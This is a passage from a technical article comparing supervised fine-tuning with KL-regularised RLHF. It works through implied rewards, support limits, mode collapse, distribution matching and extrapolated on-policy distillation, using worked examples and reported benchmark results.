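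One comparison fits poorly with the theory. The derivation is about whole responses, but only the token-level version of the weighting works. Weighting the loss by the probability of the whole response left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.8%, no better than before training. A 200-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a probability of only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the weighted loss almost vanishes.

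DFT also changes the objective. Since π ∇ log π equals ∇π, it maximises the probability of the demonstrations instead of their log-probability, as Wu and colleagues show in an appendix. Averaged over many demonstrators, the objective is Σ_y p_demo(y|x) π(y|x). So DFT, unlike SFT, maximises the expected value of a fixed reward, p_demo(y|x). But it has no KL penalty, so the best policy always gives the demonstrators' most common answer. In the example, SFT ends at (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and DFT at (0, 1, 0).

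SFT and DFT already differ at the first update. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and then converts the logits to probabilities. If A, B and C are single tokens whose logits training can adjust freely, the first SFT update changes the logits in proportion to (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the first DFT update in proportion to (−0.03, 0.045, −0.015). DFT lowers the logit of C even though the demonstrators write C twice as often as the model does.

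### Does the factor 1/π show a defect?

The factor 1/π appears only because the formula averages over the model's own samples. A response with probability 0.01 has a reward of 100, but the model generates it only once in a hundred attempts, while a response with probability 0.5 has a reward of 2 and is generated half the time. In both cases, reward times probability is 1, the weight SFT gives every demonstration. The 200-token response above would have a reward of about 1.4 billion, but SFT routinely trains on such responses with the same weight of 1. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the effective reward, which is 1/π for SFT and 1 for DFT, from the multiplier on each example, which is 1 for SFT and π for DFT.

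The SFT gradient also stays bounded when the demonstrated token is unlikely. For a single token, SFT raises the demonstrated logit in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the model's probability for that token. This factor is 0.99 at a probability of 0.01 and 0.5 at a probability of 0.5, so the less likely token gets about twice the push even though its probability is fifty times lower. An estimate of this gradient from model samples would have high variance, because the rare samples that match the demonstration would get very large weights. But SFT doesn't sample from the model, so we can't conclude from the identity alone that its updates are unstable.

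*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same gradient but reaches the opposite remedy to DFT, which gives more weight to what the model already assigns high probability. It describes SFT as giving every demonstration the same advantage, with a baseline of zero. It proposes subtracting the model's current success rate on the question, so that demonstrations count for less where the model already succeeds.

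The objection does not refute DFT's results, and SFT does push harder on unlikely tokens. Whether that is harmful depends on what those tokens contain. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary SFT with an objective essentially equivalent to DFT and with SFT that skips tokens with a probability below 0.2. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 22.7% with SFT, 36.5% with the DFT-like objective and 38.2% with the skipping rule. The skipping rule does not cancel 1/π for the tokens it keeps, so most of the gain seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens.

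Ignoring low-probability tokens is a good idea only if the model already knows the subject. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens of the mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81. For medical questions the average was about 0.5, and SFT and the DFT-like objective performed about equally well. For puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, the average was about 0.01. On these puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B reached 35.2% exact matches with SFT and 0% with the DFT-like objective. If the 1/π factor were a general defect of SFT, removing it should not have prevented the model from learning the task.

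### Anchoring and group rewards

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar dependence on subject. They trained Llama-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. On the medical data, DFT moved the model far from its starting point. Their method, ASFT, adds a penalty of 0.05 times the KL divergence between the starting model and the current one. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

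| Subject (before training) | Training examples | SFT | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (31.4) | 10,000 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Medicine (31.4) | 30,000 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 42.0 |
| Medicine (31.4) | 100,000 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
| Mathematics (12.6) | 10,000 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 28.8 |
| Mathematics (12.6) | 30,000 | 19.9 | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| Mathematics (12.6) | 100,000 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 30.5 |

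With 10,000 medical examples, DFT left the model worse than before training. The penalty alone does not explain ASFT's advantage, because adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT lowered its medical score to 31.0%. Combining DFT with the penalty makes sense because the penalty prevents the collapse that DFT's fixed reward would otherwise cause, much as it does in RLHF. However, ASFT puts the starting model first in the KL divergence, whereas RLHF puts the policy first.

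*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) traced the collapse by sorting tokens from held-out medical examples into five groups by their probability before training, then following each group during DFT. Tokens with a high initial probability rose to near certainty, and those with the lowest fell towards zero, as C does in the example. Taking the weights from a frozen copy of the starting model breaks this loop. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that change alone added 14.8 percentage points to the share of mathematics problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

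Group Fine-Tuning (GFT) starts from the same diagnosis as DFT but departs much further from SFT. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) collects eight responses to each prompt: one demonstration, three from a larger model and four from the model in training. Each response is weighted by its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so responses that score below average get a negative weight. A second rule cancels the 1/π factor only for tokens whose probability is below a threshold, so that the model still learns from somewhat unlikely tokens.

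On the competition benchmark AMC23, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 46.1% with GFT, against 44.8% with GRPO, 36.4% with DFT and 31.3% with SFT. GFT used 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, while SFT used 100,000 single demonstrations. The comparison is weak evidence about the SFT gradient, because GFT adds graded scores, negative signals and feedback on responses outside the data, all of which the SFT reward lacks. GFT also needs a way to score responses, as any reinforcement learning does.

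On AMC23 and Minerva Math, DFT's advantage over SFT was smaller in these runs than in the original paper. With the same model and training collection, Wu and colleagues had reported 18.8% for SFT and 38.1% for DFT on AMC23, a gap of 19 points. Gan and colleagues found a gap of 5. On Minerva Math, DFT had led by 8 points, but the later runs showed a tie. The untrained model also scored higher in the later runs, so the testing conditions differed, but the size of DFT's advantage clearly depends on the set-up. ASFT, which beat SFT at every data size in its own paper, scored below SFT on five of the six benchmarks that Gan and colleagues report for this model.

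### Pushing down the model's own responses

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) supplies the negative signals that SFT seems to lack by treating the model's own responses as bad examples. It pairs each demonstration with a response from the model and trains the model to prefer the demonstration. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a linear version of SPIN has the same expected gradient as SFT.

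In the linear version, the update raises the log-probability of the demonstration and lowers that of a fresh sample from the current model by the same weight:

E_{y∼p_demo}[ ∇ log π(y|x) ] − E_{y∼π}[ ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The first term is the SFT update. The second is a policy gradient in which every response earns the same reward, and it is zero:

E_{y∼π}[ ∇ log π(y|x) ] = Σ_y π(y|x) × ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

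The same cancellation reduces the method in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* to SFT on average, no matter how flexible the model is.

In the example, the reference model samples A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pushing A down changes their logits by (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), pushing B down changes them by (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), and pushing C down changes them by (0.6, 0.3, −0.9). Weighted by the sampling probabilities, these changes sum to zero. Training pushes A down most often, but A rises whenever B or C is pushed down. The changes don't fully cancel in any single batch, so linear SPIN spends compute on sampling that only adds noise to the gradient.

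The theorem depends on equal weights and fresh samples. Standard SPIN passes the difference between the two responses through a logistic function. This gives some pairs more weight than others, so the pushes may not cancel. Samples from an older copy of the model also break the result. If the samples kept coming from the reference model, the linear update to the logits would stay at (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) even after the model matched the demonstrators, and training would move the model past them. With fresh samples, a negative signal can change the expected update only if it is stronger for some of the model's responses than for others.

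## Is SFT strictly narrower than RLHF?

Since SFT shares its optimum with KL-regularised RLHF under one particular reward, it is tempting to conclude that SFT is simply RLHF with a single reward allowed. The argument has three premises:

1. Every SFT problem has the same optimal policy as some KL-regularised RLHF problem, namely the one with the SFT-implied reward β log(p_demo/π_ref).
2. In RLHF, the designer can choose any reward.
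3. In SFT, the demonstrations fix the reward.

If all three hold, RLHF can target every policy that SFT can, and some that SFT can't, so SFT is strictly narrower.

Each premise is close to true, but the argument depends on the RLHF designer being free to choose the reward while the SFT designer must use whatever data exist. If the SFT designer can also choose the data, most of the conclusion no longer holds. Premise 1 also has exceptions, some of which are policies that SFT can target but RLHF cannot.

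### When the designer can choose the data

Every finite reward has an optimal policy π*, and SFT converges to π* if the demonstrations come from it, as in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 0 and 2.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proved the general result behind this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They put two rewards in the same class if they differ only by a reward shift. If π_ref gives every response some probability, each class contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), where π is the optimal policy for the whole class. They conclude that "we do not lose any generality" by writing rewards this way. They used the result for preference data, but it holds wherever π comes from, and replacing π with p_demo gives the SFT-implied reward. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to rewards that score a response after every token.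 There, two rewards are equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the text before the latest token.

So if the SFT designer can choose any data distribution and the RLHF designer any finite reward, SFT can reach every policy that RLHF can. Under those conditions, calling SFT a "special case", as Wang and colleagues do, can't mean that it reaches fewer policies. Their diagram places SFT and DPO in the same space of rewards paired with optimal policies, and the two differ only in the direction they move through it.

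Sampling from π* for a new reward is about as hard as the problem that RL training is meant to solve, so a designer needs another way to produce training examples in the right proportions, such as filtering or weighting.

### When the demonstrations are given

SFT is narrower than RLHF when the demonstrations are fixed. If a team has ten thousand human-written answers and can't get more, SFT has one target for each prompt, p_demo. RLHF with the same reference model and a free choice of reward has as many targets as there are policies.

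But to make B more likely relative to A than the demonstrators did, the second team has to know that B is better, and that extra knowledge comes from comparisons, a checking program or the designer's own opinion. A team with only the demonstrations has no grounds for preferring any other reward to the one they imply. In this case, SFT lacks the extra information and the freedom to use it, but a model could learn the same policy from examples if they existed.

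RLHF is the narrower method when the reward is fixed and the data can vary. Suppose the reward is 1 for B and 0 for A and C, and the designer can adjust only β. For any β, the optimal policy keeps A six times as likely as C, as in the reference model. The demonstrators write A only 1.5 times as often as C, so no β reproduces their distribution, while SFT can learn it directly.

This case is closer to normal practice than premise 2 suggests. In the InstructGPT pipeline, the reward came from labellers' rankings. The designers influenced it by choosing the instructions, labellers and prompts, much as designers influence demonstrations. The reward in RLHF therefore depends on data, as p_demo does, though on a different kind of data.

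Li and Liu also argue that a comparison between SFT and RL is ill-defined until one specifies where the demonstrations came from, because the same supervised loss applies to human-written answers, solutions found by search and samples accepted by a checker. Comparing SFT on weak demonstrations with RL that has a checker mixes the effect of optimising a reward with the effect of having more candidates to learn from. They recommend comparing RL with SFT on samples selected by the reward or checker.

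### Responses that one side rules out

Premise 1 depends on each distribution's support, the set of responses to which it gives non-zero probability. For any finite reward, the optimum of KL-regularised RLHF only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so it has exactly the same support as the reference model. The support of the demonstrations can differ from the reference model's in two ways.

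Demonstrations can contain a response that the reference model never gives. Suppose we add a fourth response, D, with a reference probability of exactly zero, and the demonstrators write it 10% of the time. No reward can make RLHF produce D, but minimizing the SFT loss gives it a probability of 0.1. This p_demo is therefore an SFT target with no matching RLHF problem, so premise 1 is false.

Demonstrations can also leave out a response that the reference model gives. If the demonstrators answer with B 70% of the time, C 30% and A never, the implied reward for A is minus infinity. Finite rewards can come close to this distribution. Rewards of −10 for A, 0.85 for B and 1.10 for C give A a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and a lower reward for A would reduce it further.

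The infinite reward can't be used for training because the RLHF objective then gives the same score to every policy a trainer could produce. Under the SFT-implied reward, the objective equals −β KL(π ‖ p_demo), which is minus infinity for any policy that gives A nonzero probability, and a language model's softmax output layer always does. The SFT loss, however, remains finite and usable.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the same mismatch for a reward of 1 for valid responses and 0 for invalid ones. As β falls towards zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to valid responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The forward KL from the filtered model to the optimal policy shrinks to zero, but the reverse KL is infinite at every β, so the filtered model cannot be the target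 of a reverse-KL objective.

This matters for real datasets because many hold only one response to each prompt. Taking such a dataset literally as p_demo gives every other response an implied reward of minus infinity. Premise 1 is still useful for describing where ideal training would end, with p_demo as the broader distribution that the examples came from, but it doesn't provide a reward that an RL trainer could use.

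### Accessible support

Softmax models give almost every response some probability, so the example of response D does not strictly apply to them, but a tiny probability can have nearly the same effect as zero. Suppose D has a reference probability of one in a billion. For the optimal policy to answer D half the time, D needs a reward advantage of 20.7β, which is only about 2 when β = 0.1. A reward function can easily supply that advantage, but an RL run that samples a million responses from the reference model has only a 0.1% chance of producing D at all, and it cannot reward a response it never samples. SFT needs someone to write D, but it then trains on D at full weight.

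Li and Liu therefore replace strict support with "accessible support", the behaviours that a model can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. They call it elicitation when training makes accessible behaviours more reliable and creation when it brings new behaviours within reach. They distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | Where the desired behaviour lies | What SFT needs | What RL needs |
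|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model already produces it often | Demonstrations that cover it | A reward that favours it |
| Tail reweighting | It appears only in many repeated attempts | Examples of the rare successes | Enough samples and a way to recognise success |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | It requires a series of unlikely steps | Examples from search, tools or a stronger source | Search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools |
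| Unsupported | The model gives it no probability | New information | New information |

Instruction following and formatting often belong to demonstration-covered elicitation, where the two methods can look alike because both stabilise something the model already does. Tail reweighting is the easiest category to misread, because a benchmark score can jump when RL makes a rare, correct answer common, which can look like a new ability. Li and Liu suggest checking whether the original model already produces the answer given many attempts. If it does, ordinary SFT probably did worse than RL only because its dataset lacked those successes.

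Drawing more samples of complete answers is not enough for barrier-crossing discovery, because the model's attempts leave the path before reaching the end. A search procedure can retain promising partial solutions, and a reward for useful steps can reinforce them before any attempt succeeds. Li and Liu accept that RL can help create capabilities in this way, but they attribute this more to combining RL with search or interaction than to reward maximisation alone.

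Li and Liu write that SFT has nothing to imitate in the unsupported regime, but this holds only if nobody else can demonstrate the behaviour. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that demonstrations from a richer source can teach a model things it rarely or never did. SFT on demonstrations from a person or a stronger model can therefore teach behaviour that RL from the model's own samples would not reach. Li and Liu would count those demonstrations as new information, which is reasonable, but SFT can use that information directly.

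Accessible support is also hard to measure. Li and Liu present it as a diagnostic idea with no unique estimator. It depends on the model, the sampling method, the evaluation and the budget. With a large enough budget, a behaviour that was behind a barrier becomes one in the tail. The idea helps us ask what an RL run could have found, but it cannot set a fixed boundary between the two methods.

### What expected reward alone cannot specify

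Setting β to zero produces a larger gap in SFT's favour. The objective is then the average reward, so if response length is limited, always giving one highest-scoring response is optimal. A mixture of responses can be optimal only if they all tie for the highest reward, and then every other mixture of them is equally good.

Suppose a designer wants half of all generated biographies to be about women. If a biography earns a reward of 1 when it is about a woman and 0 when it is about a man, the average reward is highest when every biography is about a woman. If both earn the same reward, every share of women is equally good. No reward that scores each biography separately makes 50% the only best share. SFT can target a 50% share, since the designer only has to supply training biographies of which half are about women.

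Standard RLHF scores each response separately, but a reward that scores groups of responses can specify a mixture. Suppose the model writes two biographies independently, and the pair earns a reward of 1 if exactly one of them is about a woman. If a share μ of the model's biographies are about women, the expected reward is 2μ(1 − μ), which is highest when μ is one half. This reward fixes only the share of biographies about women, not the rest of the distribution.

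Korbak and colleagues, in their paper on the Bayesian reading of RLHF, stress that the collapse onto top-scoring responses happens because the objective always penalises probability on anything less than the best. It would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly.

In one experiment in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) trained the language model GPT-2 with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other. Before training, GPT-2 used the word in about 5 of every 10,000 texts. A wide variety of texts can earn the full reward, and repeating "Paris" earns nothing more. Yet training on the reward alone produced a model whose texts varied very little and repeated "Paris" as often as possible. Repetition makes the word more likely to appear at least once, and the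 objective doesn't penalize it.

In another experiment, the aim was text that a classifier would label "very positive". Khalifa and colleagues compared three kinds of RL by drawing 10,000 samples from each trained model:

- With the classifier's verdict as the only reward, the samples differed from one another but repeated phrases such as "high quality performance" within a single text.
- With the verdict multiplied by GPT-2's own probability for the text, there was a single best text and no ties. All 10,000 samples were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism.
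- With the verdict as the reward and a KL penalty, two texts still made up about 80% of the samples.

The result with the KL penalty is surprising because the optimal policy would have kept GPT-2's relative probabilities among the very positive texts, and GPT-2 spreads its probability over far more than two of them. The training run almost certainly did not reach the optimum.

Later work on reasoning models describes a similar pattern. When a program marks answers only as correct or incorrect, a policy that gives varied correct answers has the same expected reward as one that repeats a single correct answer, as Dymetman points out. In practice, however, training can still reduce variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learned policies that often settle on a narrow subset of equally rewarded outcomes, and *Benefits and Pitfalls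 of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without a KL penalty, a model's outputs keep becoming less varied.

Whether this is a loss depends on the task. If a question has one correct short answer, users want a model that always gives it. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people hold, which a model should know about but not repeat in half of its answers. Korbak and colleagues concede that for translation or summarisation one may care only about the best output, though they add that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is. For biographies, stories or suggestions, a mixture of responses is often part of what people want, and a reward on single responses cannot specify that mixture.

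### How the KL penalty restores mixtures

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy usually spreads probability over several responses. Expected reward changes linearly as probability moves from one response to another, but the penalty grows faster the further the policy moves from the reference model. The optimum is the point beyond which moving further would add more penalty than reward.

This makes the target of 50% women possible. Khalifa and colleagues began with a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, of which 7.4% of the outputs were about women. They looked for the distribution closest to this model, in reverse KL, among all those with a share of 50%. The solution multiplies the probability of every woman's biography by the same factor, exp(λ), and then rescales so that everything sums to 1. Dymetman gives the formula for the λ that takes a starting share s to a target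 share μ:

λ = log( μ / (1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − s) / s )

For s = 0.074 and μ = 0.5, λ is 2.53. The resulting mixture is the unique optimal policy of KL-regularised RLHF with a reward of 1 for women's biographies, 0 for men's, and β = 1/2.53 = 0.40. No reward could specify this mixture at β = 0.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, state that a reward on single sequences cannot define a target distribution with desired shares of certain outputs. This is true when RL maximises expected reward alone, but it is too pessimistic when there is a KL penalty, because their formula for the best KL-regularised policy has the same form as their formula for the distribution with the desired shares. They also call the targets available to KL-regularised RL restrictive, but the reward β log(p/π_ref) makes any distribution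 p with the same support as π_ref the optimum. A theorem that Rafailov and colleagues published a year later confirms that none of these distributions is excluded.

Their objection that the target is implicit is stronger. A designer who sets the reward to 1 and β to 0.40 has not written "50%" anywhere, and the result depends on the starting model. If 20% of that model's biographies had been about women, the same settings would have produced 76%. Dymetman suggests choosing the target share directly, measuring the starting share on a batch of samples, and calculating β from the two. With SFT, the designer sets the share in the data and does not need to know the model's starting share.

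A model trained towards a specified distribution may not reach it. Khalifa and colleagues minimised the forward KL to their target, as SFT does, but used weighted samples instead of a dataset. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, against a target of 50%. When they set target shares for four professions at once, science rose from 1.5% to about 20% against a target of 40%, while business and sports came close to their targets of 10%. When they required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, 75% were about scientists and 29% about women.

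KL-regularised RL also has difficulty keeping a mixture of responses when β is small. In the three-response example with a reward of 1 for B and β = 0.05, A and C together keep a probability of about 5 in a billion. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives every response some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse, but that probability can be as small as in this example.

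The usual network may not be able to represent the optimum either. Dymetman shows this with a small example. The responses are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and the reference model produces a valid one 35% of the time. The model being trained chooses its last token based only on the second, so it cannot check whether the last token matches the first. At β = 0.2, KL-regularised RL put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, whereas the filtered model gives about 49% to the other six valid sequences. At β = 0.1, RL put 97% on just one of the three.

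Dymetman also fitted the same limited model to the filtered model by minimizing forward KL, as SFT on valid samples would. This version kept much more variety but produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. So when the network cannot represent the target, RL preserves validity but loses variety, and SFT does the reverse. Dymetman regards the collapse under RL as the failure, because the collapsed model ends up further from the filtered model than necessary, but a user who needs valid sequences might well prefer it.

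*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that minimizing forward KL would cover the whole target distribution but requires samples from it, which are normally unavailable when a reward defines the target. SFT avoids this problem because its demonstrators have already supplied the samples.

### Which policies each method can reach

The table lists the policies that can be the unique optimum for one prompt, assuming that the network can represent any distribution, that training finds the optimum, and that rewards are given only to single responses.

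| Method | What the designer can choose | Possible unique optima |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Any data distribution | Any policy |
| SFT | Nothing, because the demonstrations are given | p_demo only |
| RLHF, β > 0 | Any finite reward | Any policy with exactly the support of π_ref |
| RLHF, β > 0 | Any reward, with minus infinity allowed for some responses | Any policy whose support lies within that of π_ref |
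| RLHF, β > 0 | Only β, because the reward is given | A single curve of policies, from near π_ref towards its highest-scoring responses |
| Expected reward, β = 0 | Any reward | Only policies that always give the same response |

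## What a fixed set of demonstrations leaves out

With the demonstrations fixed, SFT has one target per prompt, while RLHF can still train toward any policy with the same support as the reference model. The difference matters only if someone wants one of those other policies. Labellers may prefer responses that few of them can write, or a developer may want to forbid something the demonstrators sometimes do. Demonstrations also include the demonstrators' habits along with the qualities the developer wants, and they may show those qualities to a lesser degree than the developer wants.

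### Rankings that the demonstrators do not follow

Suppose the prompt in the three-response example asks for a poem, and A is a sonnet, B is free verse and C is a limerick. The demonstrators write sonnets 30% of the time because they often don't have time to write a good one. Other people compare pairs of poems and choose the sonnet over either alternative 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices scores A one point above B and C, because σ(1) = 0.73. With β = 1, RLHF ends at (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). SFT ends at (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which makes sonnets half as common as before training.

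The SFT-implied reward for A is −0.69, the lowest of the three. Demonstrations reflect skill, time and effort as well as taste, and the implied reward can't separate taste from the rest. Srivastava and Aggarwal observe that people recognise good responses more easily than they write them, which applies to cases like this one. But a labeller who can't write a proof may also miss an error in one.

### Penalties and bans

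Now suppose that A is dangerous medical advice, which careless demonstrators give 30% of the time. At its optimum, SFT reproduces the advice at the same rate. An RLHF designer can keep the implied reward for B and C and subtract a penalty c from A. The optimal policy is then proportional to

(0.3 exp(−c/β), 0.5, 0.2)

A penalty of 6.1β reduces A to about one response in a thousand. B and C rise to 0.71 and 0.29, keeping the ratio the demonstrators gave them. The designer only has to recognise the bad response, not write a better one. Deleting the bad examples would also work, but then the demonstrations would no longer be fixed.

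SFT copies mistakes at about the rate at which they occur in the demonstrations. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teacher models on eight-item lists, a fifth of which ended one item early. The teachers then made this error in 19% to 22% of their samples. Before SFT, the student models made it at most once in 808 samples. After SFT on the teachers' samples, the students' error rates rose by 19 to 23 percentage points across six pairs of models. When the injected error was a repeated item instead of a missing one, the increase was again close to the teacher's rate.

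Li and colleagues also found that testing students by always choosing the most likely next token, a common method, can hide errors they learned from their teacher. Tested this way, nearly all of the Qwen3 students' lists were valid, even though the students made the teacher's error at its full rate when sampling.

### Style and other incidental features

Because the implied reward depends only on relative frequency, it also favours habits that do not make a response better. Suppose that the reference model answers a question correctly half the time and the demonstrators do so 75% of the time. The demonstrators also like bullet points, which they use in 60% of answers, compared with 10% for the reference model. If formatting and correctness are independent in both, the implied reward is the sum of a term for each. With β = 1, the advantage of a correct answer over an incorrect one is

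log(0.75/0.5) − log(0.25/0.5) = 1.10

and the advantage of bullet points over plain text is

log(0.6/0.1) − log(0.4/0.9) = 2.60

A wrong answer with bullet points therefore scores higher than a correct answer in plain text. A designer who cares only about correctness can give correct answers a reward of 1.10 and ignore formatting. RLHF then produces correct answers 75% of the time and leaves bullet points at 10%. SFT on these demonstrations cannot reach that policy because it has to match both how often they are correct and how often they use bullet points.

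*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) makes a related argument, predicting that RL should need fewer trainable parameters than SFT because the model has less to store. Demonstrations come without labels for which features matter, so a model trained with SFT has to learn the irrelevant details along with the useful structure. In RL, a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per sampled response, but only the features that affect the reward correlate with it. With repeated sampling, the useful signal adds up and the rest averages out.

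The test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was frozen, and only a tiny add-on to it was trained. The model scored 76% before training.

| Trained parameters | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

The result fits the prediction but doesn't establish the cause. SFT used written solutions from a dataset while RL used the model's own responses, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs. The same untrained model scored 88.2% in another evaluation in the paper, so some of the rise from 76% may come from learning the expected answer format. The capacity argument weakens as the add-on grows, since SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters. A larger model can store the irrelevant details, but the SFT loss still trains it to reproduce them.

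### Going further in the same direction

Sometimes the demonstrators improve on the reference model in the right way but not by enough. A designer can then multiply the implied reward by a factor λ while leaving the KL penalty alone. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × ( p_demo(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^λ

At λ = 0 this is the reference model and at λ = 1 it is the demonstration distribution. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between them, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the demonstrations. In the running example:

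| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If B is the best response, raising λ helps until about 2.7, where B's probability peaks at about 0.62. Raising it further hurts because probability shifts to C, which has the highest ratio to the reference model.

There is an exact condition for when extrapolation helps. Let q(x, y) be the true quality of a response. Differentiating the average quality of π_λ gives

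d/dλ E_{y∼π_λ}[ q ] = Cov_{y∼π_λ}( q, log( p_demo / π_ref ) )

So raising λ slightly above 1 improves quality if the demonstrators' better responses tend to have a higher implied reward. The covariance between quality and implied reward can change sign as λ grows, as it does for B. If A were the best response, the covariance would already be negative at λ = 1, and extrapolation would only lower quality.

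Extrapolation also exaggerates incidental features. In the bullet-point example, setting λ = 2 raises the share of answers that are correct from 75% to 90% and the share that use bullet points from 60% to 95%.

### On-policy distillation as a test

Human demonstrators leave only samples, so nobody can calculate p_demo exactly. If the demonstrator is another language model, its probability for any response is available, and one can compute the implied reward directly. On-policy distillation (OPD) uses these probabilities to train a student model on its own responses. A teacher model p gives the probability of each token the student writes, and training minimises the reverse KL from the student to the teacher. With the teacher as the demonstrator, KL-regularised RLHF under the SFT-implied reward minimises the same reverse KL, so OPD is KL-regularised RL at λ = 1. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026)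 derive this equivalence in *Learning beyond Teacher* and note that π_ref can be any model, because it appears in both the reward and the penalty and cancels. When λ differs from 1, π_ref no longer cancels, and the choice of reference changes the target.

Their method, ExOPD, sets λ to 1.25. In practice, they reward each token only for its own log ratio and ignore its effect on later tokens. This doesn't change the target at λ = 1, but at other values, applying the formula token by token generally gives a different distribution from applying it to whole responses.

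In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode. They trained one copy with RL on 57,000 math problems and another on 25,000 coding problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a program that passed all tests. They then used both copies as teachers for a single student, which started from the original model. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four math competitions and three coding benchmarks.

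| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist teacher for the subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, SFT on teachers' responses | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| Student, OPD (λ = 1) | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Student, ExOPD (λ = 1.25) | 47.7 | 62.0 |

As the formula predicts, λ = 1 roughly reproduced the teachers, and values below 1 gave accuracy and response lengths between those of the original model and the teacher. ExOPD beat both teachers, though by less than two points. With the math teacher alone, it reached 48.0% after 50 steps, while training the teacher for another 100 steps with ordinary RL brought it only to 46.9%. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Responses also grew longer as λ increased.

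The student did not match a much larger teacher. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7% on mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 35.1% with SFT, 42.6% with OPD and 45.3% with ExOPD. Here the log ratio compares the teacher with the student's starting model, so it includes all their other differences as well as what the teacher learned from RL. In a separate experiment with a smaller teacher, Yang and colleagues replaced the student's starting model in the ratio with the teacher's own pre-RL version, which removed many of those other differences and improved the results.

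### Where extrapolation fails

Later experiments did not reproduce the advantage over the teacher. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ExOPD on four student-teacher pairs in which the teacher was the student's starting model after RL training. It also tested the paper's own method, RIDE, which extrapolates the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three sets of competition problems.

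| Starting model | Before | Teacher | OPD | ExOPD | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.3 |

Li and colleagues blame noise for ExOPD doing worse than OPD at λ = 1.25. ExOPD estimates the log ratio from one sampled token at each position, and extrapolation adds a variance term that grows with (λ − 1)². However, their measurements put the minimum total variance near λ = 1.14. Because the variance is quadratic in λ, it should stay below its λ = 1 level until about λ = 1.28, so noise does not explain the worse result. Ordinary OPD also left three of the four students worse than before training, which suggests that something besides extrapolation went wrong in those runs. RIDE did better, but on three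 pairs its lead over the teacher was within the variation between training runs.

The limit on answer length can determine whether extrapolation raises or lowers accuracy. In a math experiment with ExOPD's published settings, Li, Jiang and colleagues found that a larger λ reduced accuracy when they cut answers off at 16,000 tokens but increased it when they allowed 32,000. Extrapolation had made the answers longer, so more of them hit the lower limit.
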